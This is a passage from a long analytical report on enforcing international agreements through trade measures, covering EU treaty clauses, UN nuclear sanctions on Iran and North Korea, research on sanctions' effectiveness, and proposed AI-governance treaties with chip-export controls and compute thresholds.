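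The clauses therefore work mainly as participation linkage, giving Paris Agreement members a reason to stay. Nobody has invoked one. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but it has no trade agreement with the EU that contains such a clause. Argentina, a Mercosur member whose president has been hostile to climate policy, has not left, though it's hard to know how much Mercosur's trade agreement with the EU influenced that choice.

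The EU–UK agreement has a separate remedy for less dramatic changes. Article 411 allows "rebalancing measures" if significant differences in labour, environmental, climate or subsidy policy materially affect trade or investment between the two sides. The side taking the measures does not have to prove a breach, but it needs reliable evidence of the economic effect, and the measures may go no further than strictly necessary. The EU might have a case if Britain weakened a climate rule for its steelmakers and they took sales from EU competitors, but not if Britain weakened a rule on home heating and emissions rose just as much without affecting trade.

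### Security alignment in American trade agreements

The American agreements that Garcia-Santaolalla describes make trade terms depend on commitments of a different kind. Under the agreement Malaysia signed in October 2025, the United States can notify Malaysia when it restricts imports from a third country for economic or national security reasons. Malaysia must then adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for doing so. The agreement also commits Malaysia to cooperate on export controls.

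Under another provision, if Malaysia makes a new trade agreement with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail, the United States may terminate its agreement with Malaysia and reimpose the "reciprocal" tariff that President Trump introduced in April 2025.

EU clauses name commitments that both parties have accepted, usually in a treaty open to most of the world. Malaysia instead agreed to follow security decisions that the United States had not yet made, and the United States did not agree to follow Malaysia's. Malaysia also faces a harsher penalty. When the EU suspends a preference, the other party's exports face the ordinary WTO tariff. The United States could reimpose its reciprocal tariff, which is added to the ordinary American tariff and varies by country. Doing so would probably breach both the most-favoured-nation rule and American tariff bindings.

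That threat has since lost its legal basis. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the reciprocal tariffs does not authorise tariffs. The president can still impose tariffs under other laws, but these set more conditions. One allows a tariff of up to 15 per cent for 150 days unless Congress extends it, and others require an investigation first. The ruling did not in itself cancel Malaysia's promises, but it made the penalty for breaking them slower to impose and less certain.

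## United Nations sanctions for nuclear violations

The United Nations Security Council can order nearly every state to cut trade with a violator, regardless of their trade agreements. An essential-element clause, by contrast, binds only the parties to one agreement, and the aggrieved side may lack the votes to use it. The Council has used its power most persistently against the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea.

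### From inspection to trade ban

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. Those five (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are also the permanent members of the Security Council. Every other member must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that no nuclear material goes into weapons. The treaty contains no penalties, so a breach leads to economic sanctions only through four steps:

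1. Inspectors find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, for example by hiding material or refusing access. They don't have to prove that it is building a bomb.
2. The IAEA's board, made up of 35 governments, votes on whether the state is in non-compliance.
3. The board reports the state to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
4. The Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions.

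Governments can delay the process at each vote. The IAEA's statute obliges the board to report non-compliance but sets no deadline. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, over uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the board then put off the report three times and sent it only in September 2026. The board can also report a state if the agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing, so a government can't avoid a referral simply by locking inspectors out.

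The Security Council doesn't have to act on a referral, and it can act without one, even if no treaty has been broken. Under the UN Charter, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then lets it order measures short of armed force, including a complete or partial halt to economic relations. The Council can therefore act against a state that never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and it can demand more than the treaty does. For instance, NPT members may enrich uranium for power stations under inspection, but the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching altogether.

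### Why a Council decision prevails over a trade agreement

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over those in any other international agreement if the two conflict. A binding Council order to ban a country's goods therefore overrides a treaty promise to admit them. GATT Article XXI(c) also permits such a ban within trade law.

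The International Court of Justice applied Article 103 in this way in 1992. The United States and Britain wanted Libya to hand over two men suspected of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya replied that a 1971 treaty on aircraft sabotage entitled it to try them itself, and asked the court to protect that right. The Council then ordered Libya to surrender the suspects and imposed sanctions on it. In a provisional ruling, the court held that the duty to obey the Council prevailed over any rights the 1971 treaty gave Libya.

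If the Council ordered a ban on Norvian furniture, Estria would not have to show that Norvia had injured it, that the penalty was proportionate or that there was an emergency. Every other UN member would have to impose the ban too, which would solve the problem in the ten-state climate example, where no single victim could justify a large enough penalty. States normally have to do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but a resolution that "calls upon" them to act is usually only a recommendation. The order would also have to cover furniture, so an order to stop selling fishing gear to Norvia would not be enough.

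Courts have also limited how governments carry out these orders. In 2008 the EU's top court annulled an EU regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Security Council's terrorism list, because he was given no chance to answer the evidence against him. The court reviewed only the EU's regulation, not the Council's resolution, but an EU government could still have to disobey either the Council or the court.

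The main obstacle to sanctions is the Security Council's voting rule. A binding decision needs votes from at least nine of the fifteen members and no vote against from a permanent member, though permanent members can abstain without blocking it. Since any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions against itself or a friend, the Council can sanction only states that none of them is willing to protect.

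### Iran from the first referral to the 2015 deal

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after discovering years of undeclared nuclear work. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, and Russia and China voted in favour rather than protecting Iran. The Council first demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and imposed sanctions in stages when it didn't.

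| Resolution | Main content |
|---|---|
| 1696 (July 2006) | Demand to suspend enrichment, with no sanctions yet |
| 1737 (December 2006) | Ban on supplies for enrichment and missiles; asset freezes; a sanctions committee |
| 1747 (March 2007) | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes |
| 1803 (March 2008) | Travel bans; wider controls on goods with civilian and military uses |
| 1929 (June 2010) | Ban on selling Iran tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons; ban on work on nuclear-capable missiles; a panel of experts |

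Another resolution in September 2008 repeated the earlier demands. Oil exports paid for much of the Iranian government's budget, but none of these resolutions banned them, and Russia and China would not have agreed to a ban.

The United States and the EU imposed their own sanctions on Iran's oil exports. At the end of 2011, Congress threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank, but exempted banks from countries that significantly reduced their purchases. The EU banned imports of Iranian oil from July 2012 and stopped European companies from insuring the tankers that carried it. SWIFT, the Belgian company that runs the main messaging network between banks, disconnected the Iranian banks under EU sanctions.

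Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels of oil a day in 2011 and about 1.1 million in 2013, according to the US Energy Information Administration. At $100 a barrel, that drop of 1.4 million barrels a day was worth about $51 billion a year. From February 2013, American law also pushed the remaining buyers to keep their payments in local accounts, and Iran could spend that money on little except those countries' goods.

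Article 103 didn't cover these measures because the Council hadn't ordered them. They were seldom illegal without it, since Iran isn't a WTO member and refusing to buy from it was mostly retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. But the United States had a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce with Iran. When the US reimposed its sanctions in 2018, Iran sued under that treaty, and the International Court of Justice ordered the US to stop obstructing trade in food, medicine and parts needed for aircraft safety while the case continued. The same day, the US announced that it was ending the treaty. The court decided in 2021 that it could hear the case anyway.

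Iran reached an interim agreement with six powers in November 2013 and the final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in July 2015. It agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also accepted much closer inspection. In January 2016 the Council terminated its earlier resolutions, and the US and the EU lifted most of their oil and banking sanctions.

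The fall in oil income probably did much to persuade Iran to negotiate. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 after campaigning for relief from sanctions, and the interim agreement followed within months. Yet Iran had expanded its programme throughout the sanctions, from a test line of 164 centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. The six powers also gave up the Council's original demand, and the deal let Iran keep enriching with about 5,000 centrifuges. Iran probably would not have signed a deal that prohibited enrichment.

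The United States left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) dates Iran's first breaches to July 2019, more than a year later, and Iran stopped the additional inspections in February 2021. A government that faces sanctions whether or not it complies has little reason to keep complying. In any scheme of enforcement linkage, the promise of relief has to be as credible as the threat of punishment, but the US president could withdraw the relief without anyone else's consent.

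### How snapback reversed the veto

During the 2015 negotiations, Western governments worried about what would happen if Iran cheated after the Council had lifted its sanctions. Restoring them would normally take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators' answer was snapback, a procedure that restores lifted sanctions automatically unless a decision is taken to stop it. The Council put it into Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal:

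1. Any state taking part in the deal may notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance by another participant.
2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. If the Council hasn't adopted such a resolution within thirty days of the notification, the old sanctions return.

The Council would therefore vote on keeping the relief instead of restoring the sanctions. Even if the other fourteen members voted to keep it, France could veto the resolution and the sanctions would return. Russia and China gave up their power to protect Iran from the return of sanctions when they voted for Resolution 2231. The procedure was to expire on 18 October 2025, when the Council was due to close the Iranian file. Restored sanctions would not apply to contracts that companies had signed with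 Iran while the relief lasted, provided the contracts complied with the deal.

The Trump administration tried to use the procedure in August 2020. The other participants and the Council's president replied that the United States had lost the right to do so when it left the deal. The UN Secretary-General declined to act, and President Biden withdrew the claim in 2021.

France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, had never left the deal, and they notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. According to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, South Korea put forward the required draft as Council president on 8 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue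 Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that the Council voted on 19 September, with four in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto.

Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which the Council rejected on 26 September. The sanctions returned the following evening, New York time. The EU restored its own oil and banking measures two days later.

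### The objections of Russia and China

Russia, China and Iran maintain that none of this had any legal effect. They give three main reasons in a joint letter of October 2025, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. They argue that the E3 had stopped performing their own commitments under the deal and so had no standing to enforce it, and that the E3 had not exhausted the deal's procedure for settling disputes. They also say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October, which took the matter off the Council's agenda.

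The first point is the most serious. In October 2023 the E3 kept missile-related and other sanctions that the deal required them to lift, and the International Court of Justice has said that a party that doesn't fulfil its obligations can't keep the rights that go with them. The E3 answer that they were responding to Iranian breaches that had begun four years earlier. The second point has some basis in the deal, which expects a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to use the dispute procedure. The E3 started that procedure in January 2020, but the two sides disagree about whether the E3 completed it.

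The British representative replied that Resolution 2231 requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. The E3 have the better case on the wording. They were participants, they sent the notification, and the thirty days ran out three weeks before the resolution was due to expire. The expiry argument depends on the first two arguments, since the expiry date would have applied only if the old resolutions had not already come back into force. But no court has ruled on the dispute, and the Council can't settle it while its permanent members disagree.

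### Compliance since the sanctions returned

Snapback removed Russia's and China's veto over the sanctions, but not over the committee and experts meant to monitor them. Members must agree on a chair for the Iran sanctions committee and have not done so. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Russia and China rejected all eight people whom UN officials proposed for the panel of experts. On 17 September 2026, they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel, which had eleven votes in favour. The panel's mandate expired nine days later, before it had started work.

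The sanctions have no end date. They freeze assets, ban arms sales to Iran and forbid supplies for its missiles. Most members treat them as binding, but the United States says Russia does not. According to a June 2026 editorial by VOA, the American government's broadcaster, US officials accused Russia of sending Iran attack helicopters that January and of repeatedly acquiring Iranian ballistic missiles. Without a panel of experts, the Council has no independent body to check such claims.

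Snapback also ended what remained of the deal. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. It now accepts only the inspections that its basic safeguards agreement requires, and in practice it allows few of those. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before snapback, and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors then lost access to every declared site except the Bushehr power station. Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and nobody outside Iran knows how much of it survives.

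The IAEA's board finally reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. This time Russia and China voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Two months later the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran says inspections can't resume while the United States threatens to attack it again.

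The wars make it almost impossible to measure snapback's effect. Iran has lost trade to a naval blockade and to American sanctions that go much further than the Council's. The US also has more freedom than the Council to offer relief in exchange for concessions. It waived its oil sanctions under a ceasefire agreement in June 2026, then revoked the waiver on 7 July after attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. In December the UN Secretary-General still thought a deal was achievable, with limited enrichment for Iran and free passage through the strait.

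### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. They soon found that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused and, in March 1993, announced that it was leaving the treaty. Article X of the NPT allows withdrawal on three months' notice if a state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect and froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement with the United States.

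That agreement collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea declared that it was leaving the treaty the next day, saying that only one day of its notice period remained. NPT members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Council that February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

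By then it hardly mattered whether North Korea was still a party to the NPT, because the Council's power came from the UN Charter and North Korea had joined the UN in 1991. Leaving a treaty therefore doesn't free a state from this kind of enforcement, although it would free the state from a remedy that exists only in that treaty. Iranian officials have also threatened to leave the NPT, and the same reasoning would apply to Iran.

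The early sanctions on North Korea resembled those on Iran, with bans on weapons, nuclear supplies and luxury goods. After two nuclear tests in 2016 and a sixth test in 2017, the Council targeted the whole economy. It banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and limited the country's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. South Korea's trade agency estimated that North Korea's exports fell by 86 per cent in 2018, to about $240 million.

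This loss was proportionally much larger than Iran's between 2011 and 2013, yet North Korea kept its weapons. It stopped testing nuclear devices after 2017 but went on producing material for them. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 warheads. The difference may be partly political, since North Korea has no competitive elections in which a candidate could promise sanctions relief. It may also reflect what each government was asked to give up. Iran gave up some enrichment capacity, while North Korea would have had to surrender working bombs that it regards as its protection against invasion.

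China, which accounts for nearly all of North Korea's recorded trade, also had reasons not to push the country towards collapse. Much of the trade became covert. The Council's panel of experts documented tankers passing oil to North Korean ships at sea and hackers stealing cryptocurrency to replace lost export income.

In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to tighten the sanctions on North Korea after more missile tests. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, vetoed the yearly renewal of the expert panel, ending its fourteen years of monitoring. As with Iran, the sanctions stayed in force because lifting them would also take a resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Eleven countries, including the US, Japan and South Korea, then set up their own monitoring team. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On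 Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions a similar team as one possibility for Iran. Such a team can publish evidence, but it can't speak for the Council.

### The cost to civilians

Broad embargoes like the one on North Korea can also harm civilians, as the Council had learned in Iraq. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council banned almost all trade with it. *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion* (Millar and Tilahun, 2026) describes how the embargo contributed to a severe economic contraction, failing water systems and widespread deprivation. The oil-for-food programme came late and repaired only some of the damage.

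The Council turned to targeted sanctions for this reason, and since 2022 its asset freezes have included a general exemption for humanitarian aid. Millar and Tilahun argue that exemptions often fail because banks and shipping companies refuse even permitted business for fear of penalties. They want a convention to limit sanctions that harm civilians. Such a convention would face a trade-off, since the broad sanctions on oil and banking changed Iran's calculations most.

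### How often sanctions work

Iran and North Korea are only two cases. The best-known general count of sanctions, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, covers 204 episodes since the First World War in its third edition (2007). They scored both the policy result and the sanctions' contribution to it from 1 to 4, multiplied the two scores, and counted 9 or more as a success. By that measure, sanctions succeeded in 34 per cent of episodes. The rate was 51 per cent when the sender wanted a modest change, such as the release of a prisoner, and about 30 per cent when it wanted a major one.

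The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this was far too generous. In 1997 he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the previous edition and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, the target had given way to military force or had never conceded. The count depends heavily on how success is defined. The 2015 deal with Iran would count as a success if the aim was to limit enrichment, but not if it was to end it.

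The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research group, examined about 60 episodes of UN sanctions. It judged the sanctions effective at changing the target's behaviour in only 10 per cent of episodes, at restricting what the target could do in 28 per cent, and at stigmatising it for breaking a norm in 27 per cent. The difference between changing behaviour and restricting it helps explain the North Korean sanctions, which haven't stopped the country from building weapons but have probably made them slower and more expensive to build.

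The Global Sanctions Data Base is much larger. Its fourth release covers more than 1,500 cases between 1950 and 2023. Its compilers found in 2020 that the success rate of sanctions had risen until about 1995 and fallen since. They relied heavily on governments' own statements about whether sanctions had worked, which may overstate how often they did.

All these figures cover only imposed sanctions. As with WTO retaliation, the disputes that get that far tend to be the hardest, so the figures may understate what sanctions achieve. Another dataset, TIES, covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 and includes threats that senders never carried out. The political scientist Daniel Drezner found in 2003 that many disputes ended at the threat stage, and on better terms for the sender than those that went further.

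An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that 100 governments consider building a bomb and 70 decide against it because they fear sanctions. The other 30 begin work. Twelve of these stop when threatened with sanctions. The remaining 18 come under sanctions, and three of them stop. The success rate would be 17 per cent if a study counted only imposed sanctions, 50 per cent if it also counted threats, and 85 per cent if it also counted the governments that never started.

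Researchers cannot directly observe the governments that sanctions deterred, because they look the same as governments that never wanted a bomb. Leaving them out can make sanctions look less effective than they are. Selection can also make sanctions look more effective, if senders mostly threaten weak countries that were about to give in. But the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) found a pattern consistent with deterrence. Since the late 1970s, when American law made sanctions for nuclear programmes more automatic, the states that started weapons programmes have had few economic or security ties to the United States. They had the least to lose from sanctions, so their resistance is weak evidence of how the same threat affects a country that depends on American trade.

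## Trade measures in proposals for an AI treaty

No treaty yet limits how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model, so no government has used trade sanctions to enforce such a limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) identifies the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention as the first legally binding treaty on AI. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members report to a joint conference and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. It provides no trade penalties. Many other international arrangements, such as the OECD's AI principles and the G7's code of conduct for developers, are voluntary.

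Trade penalties for breaking an AI treaty exist only in researchers' proposals. Governments already restrict some AI-related trade, but not to enforce such a treaty. The EU's AI Act keeps non-compliant systems off the EU market, wherever they come from, and the United States limits exports of advanced chips under its own law. A closer example is Malaysia's 2025 trade agreement with the United States, which commits Malaysia to cooperate on export controls but does not limit AI training.

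### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states. The organization would set minimum standards, then check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. The standards might, for example, require licences for training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and for data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. National regulators would normally inspect companies, partly to keep international inspectors from learning the companies' technical secrets. The plan excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

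Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also withhold specialised chips and other inputs from those states. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, treats the import ban as required and the chip ban as optional. It suggests that a few major states could start the scheme and use their trade policies to draw in the rest. As in Nordhaus's climate club, the same penalty would apply to a state that never joined and to a member that stopped complying.

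The size of the penalty depends on which imports the ban covers. Trager and colleagues apply it to "relevant AI products" in one passage, but elsewhere they extend it to any goods whose supply chains contain uncertified AI. Estria would refuse a Norvian chatbot under either version, but only the broader one would also make it refuse a chair manufactured in a third country and designed with a Norvian model.

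The broad ban would hurt far more because so many companies now use AI. It would also be very hard to apply, since a chair carries no trace of the software used to design it. A similar detection problem ended the Montreal Protocol's plan to restrict trade in goods made with CFCs. Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where certifiers track wood through each company that handles it. A similar system for AI would require every supplier to keep honest records of the software it used.

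### Making enforcement compulsory

Punishing a treaty violator usually takes a new political decision and joint action by governments, each of which would prefer others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would make the trade bans a condition of certification, after some lead time. When a country lost its certificate, its trading partners would then already have the ban in their laws. A partner that repealed the ban to keep buying from that country could lose its own certificate, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcement.

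But the reluctance might just move to an earlier stage, because somebody has to decide that Norvia no longer qualifies, and everyone involved would know how much trade that decision would stop. The IAEA's board, for example, found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but didn't report it to the Security Council until September 2026. Trager and colleagues also consider giving the states with the most advanced AI industries a larger say in running the organisation, and those are the states whose exclusion would cost the others most.

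They also warn that if an important state left, the compulsory version could collapse into a weaker one in which members were only asked to adopt the bans, if it survived at all. The departure of a few key markets might be enough.

In an invented example, six certified states have 40, 20, 10, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the world market. Complying with the standards costs each of them 5, and losing trade with 1 per cent of the market costs 1. The example assumes that all trade between certified and uncertified states stops. If one of the smallest states leaves, each remaining member loses 10 in trade and pays 5 to comply, a total of 15. Even the largest would lose 50 if it left too, so the agreement holds.

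If a new government takes the largest state out regardless of the cost, the state with 20 per cent of the market must cut off its biggest trading partner to remain certified. Staying would cost it 45 and leaving would cost it 40, because by leaving it would regain the large market and lose the four small ones. Each small state would then face a cost of 65 for staying and 30 for leaving, so they would leave too. If the bans were optional, the second state could remain a member and keep trading with the first. The agreement would survive, but there would be no penalty for the largest state, which matters most.

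### What aviation and money-laundering controls show

Civil aviation is the closest working model. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines and airports. It publishes the results but leaves enforcement to national regulators. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the EU have related rules.

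The American penalty can be fairly mild. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. This is encouraging for the certification idea, because a limited penalty with a clear way to end it helped change how a government regulated an industry.

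But this kind of penalty is easier to use in aviation than in AI. An airline has to land in the United States to serve American passengers, while users abroad can download a model or reach it over the internet. The law also makes it much easier. The Chicago Convention requires states to recognise each other's aircraft and crew certificates only if the certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards, and the WTO agreement on services largely excludes air traffic rights. The FAA can therefore turn away airlines without breaking a trade promise, and its penalty stays within aviation. A ban on Norvian chairs would break a trade promise and penalise an industry unrelated to AI.

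Trager and colleagues also cite civil aviation's safety record. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of that improvement, and the FAA began its programme of assessing foreign regulators only in 1992.

The second model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, without a founding treaty, to fight money laundering. Its assessors examine a country's laws and test whether they achieve 11 practical outcomes, such as convicting money launderers. Countries with weak controls go on a public "grey" or "black" list. Much of the penalty comes from banks, which may avoid business with a listed country or charge more for it. A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that a grey listing reduced capital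 inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average.

According to Trager and colleagues, 76 per cent of countries complied with the task force's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. That figure mainly reflects whether governments have adopted the right rules, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on money laundering is hard to assess. An AI certifier would have the same difficulty with a government that passed an excellent licensing law but rarely inspected data centres.

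Certification can also be a heavy burden for poor countries, and without help some would face the bans only because they couldn't afford to meet the requirements. Trager and colleagues would let the new organisation monitor companies on behalf of states that can't afford a specialist regulator, much as ICAO arranged foreign experts and training for Kyrgyzstan after auditing it in 2016.

### Would the bans survive a WTO complaint?

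In an appendix on trade law, Trager and colleagues conclude that, on first inspection, the import and export controls are compatible with WTO rules. They rely on the WTO's exceptions for life and health and for security, and on its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product regulations.

The security argument is the weakest. The paper quotes the words that allow "any action which it considers necessary" but omits the list of permitted grounds that follows, and it does not discuss the 2019 ruling that Russia could not decide for itself whether an emergency existed. A state may lack a certificate only because its parliament is slow, which is not an emergency. A chip ban might fit the separate ground for goods that supply a military establishment, but that defence is awkward because the plan covers only civilian AI.

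The health exception is more promising. Trager and colleagues explain that WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Protecting lives is plainly an important aim. Trager and colleagues think the controls would probably pass the rest of the test if they effectively reduced risks from AI.

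That condition causes most of the difficulty. Withholding chips from Norvia directly limits what it can train, and refusing to import a dangerous Norvian model protects Estria's own users. Refusing to import a chair that a harmless Norvian program helped to design protects people only by putting pressure on Norvia's government. A panel might accept some indirect pressure, as the Appellate Body did in the shrimp case, but the imported shrimp in that case came from the fishing that killed the turtles.

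The shrimp case also shows a problem with certifying whole states. The first American ban failed partly because it penalised careful fishermen from unapproved countries. Under the AI plan, a careful Norvian company would lose its export markets because Norvia's regulator was inadequate. The new organisation could avoid this by inspecting such companies directly and allowing their exports. That would make the plan easier to defend legally but weaken the pressure on Norvia, since its best exporters would no longer need their government to join.

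Trager and colleagues argue that the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) favours regulations based on international standards, which the new organisation could supply. But the agreement defines an international body as one open to at least all WTO members. In 2012 the Appellate Body held that the parties to a dolphin-protection agreement were not such a body, because other countries could join only by invitation. A club of a few aligned states could fail for the same reason. The TBT Agreement may not apply to a rule about a country's whole regulatory system, since it deals with products and the methods used to make them. It also does not cover services, and many customers buy AI as a service. For services, Estria's obligations would depend partly on what it had promised under the services agreement, as the United States' obligations did in the dispute over online gambling.

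The appendix supports a ban on unsafe AI products and, somewhat less strongly, a ban on chip exports. Its case for the broad import ban, which would be the most powerful penalty, is unconvincing. States that want that ban would be wise to seek a WTO waiver first, as governments did for conflict diamonds.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a much stricter treaty. MIRI regards AI far more capable than humans as an extinction risk. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas the certification plan might only require a licence at that level. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. An executive council, initially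 made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus.

Article VI contains the main trade measure. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, subject to tracking. Sales of AI chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous approval even between members, because a state could build up a chip industry and then leave the treaty. The draft sets a presumption of denial for sales of either to non-members.

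Non-members would also need authorisation to buy other advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That would include the processors in ordinary smartphones. The presumption of denial applies only to AI chips and their equipment, so members could approve these other sales more readily, but a non-member would still depend on members' permission for much of its electronics industry.

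This is partly participation linkage, since Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as an incentive to join. It also reduces the danger directly by making it harder for outsiders to train large models, which a tariff on unrelated goods would not do. Outsiders could still rent chips in members' monitored data centres and use existing AI models. Both concessions make it easier to stay out, although the drafters suggest that members could withdraw them.

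The ban depends on a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to their production. Threatening to withhold ASML's machines would put little pressure on the Netherlands if it stayed out, because ASML is based there. China would probably object to Taiwan joining as a state, so the drafters propose a special arrangement like the one that lets nuclear inspectors work in Taiwan, which isn't a party to the NPT.

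Articles XI and XII deal with violations. An accused member must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days. If the council finds a breach, it may demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, "call for sanctions", or recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

The call for sanctions looks weak. The draft doesn't oblige members to act on it, and because the council works by consensus, either the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Permanent members of the UN Security Council can also block action against themselves, but the Security Council can still issue binding orders about other states.

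Article XII allows a single member to take protective actions without waiting for the council. Except in emergencies, it must first try other approaches, such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Trade penalties therefore come before force. They give the violator time to back down, but they would be useless against a training run already under way. By the draft's estimate, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so on the same assumptions 10,000 would take little more than a day.

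The draft also commits members not to answer a measured protective action with reprisals or sanctions. On a natural reading, this promise doesn't cover trade restrictions, because they are supposed to come before protective actions. Oddly, a state would then be protected from a retaliatory tariff if it bombed a data centre, but not if it had only imposed a tariff.

None of these articles explains how the penalties fit with existing trade obligations. They don't mention the WTO, specify which goods members could tax, cap the duty or require members to write matching suspension clauses into their trade agreements. Members could agree that the treaty overrides WTO promises among themselves, although a WTO panel might refuse to apply that agreement. They couldn't take away a non-member's WTO rights without its consent. Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration for negotiators to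 revise, so gaps are to be expected, but a government couldn't rely on the trade penalties until these were filled.

A state leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It would then face the chip ban on non-members, and other states could still take protective actions against it. The proposal cites the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent, but acknowledges that they failed to stop the country's nuclear programme.

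### A treaty with trade incentives but no trade penalty

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the main proposals since 2023 and recommended a treaty of their own. It would set a training threshold above which public AI safety institutes would have to audit each model. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models.

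They name trade and the sharing of AI's benefits as the most promising incentives for joining, but their recommended provisions include neither. The provisions make states ultimately responsible for enforcement but set no penalty for a state that fails to enforce. If Norvia's institute found a model dangerous and Norvia let the developer continue, the other members could complain, but they would have to find a sanction outside the treaty.

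| | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on training | Licence above a threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Audits above a threshold still to be set |
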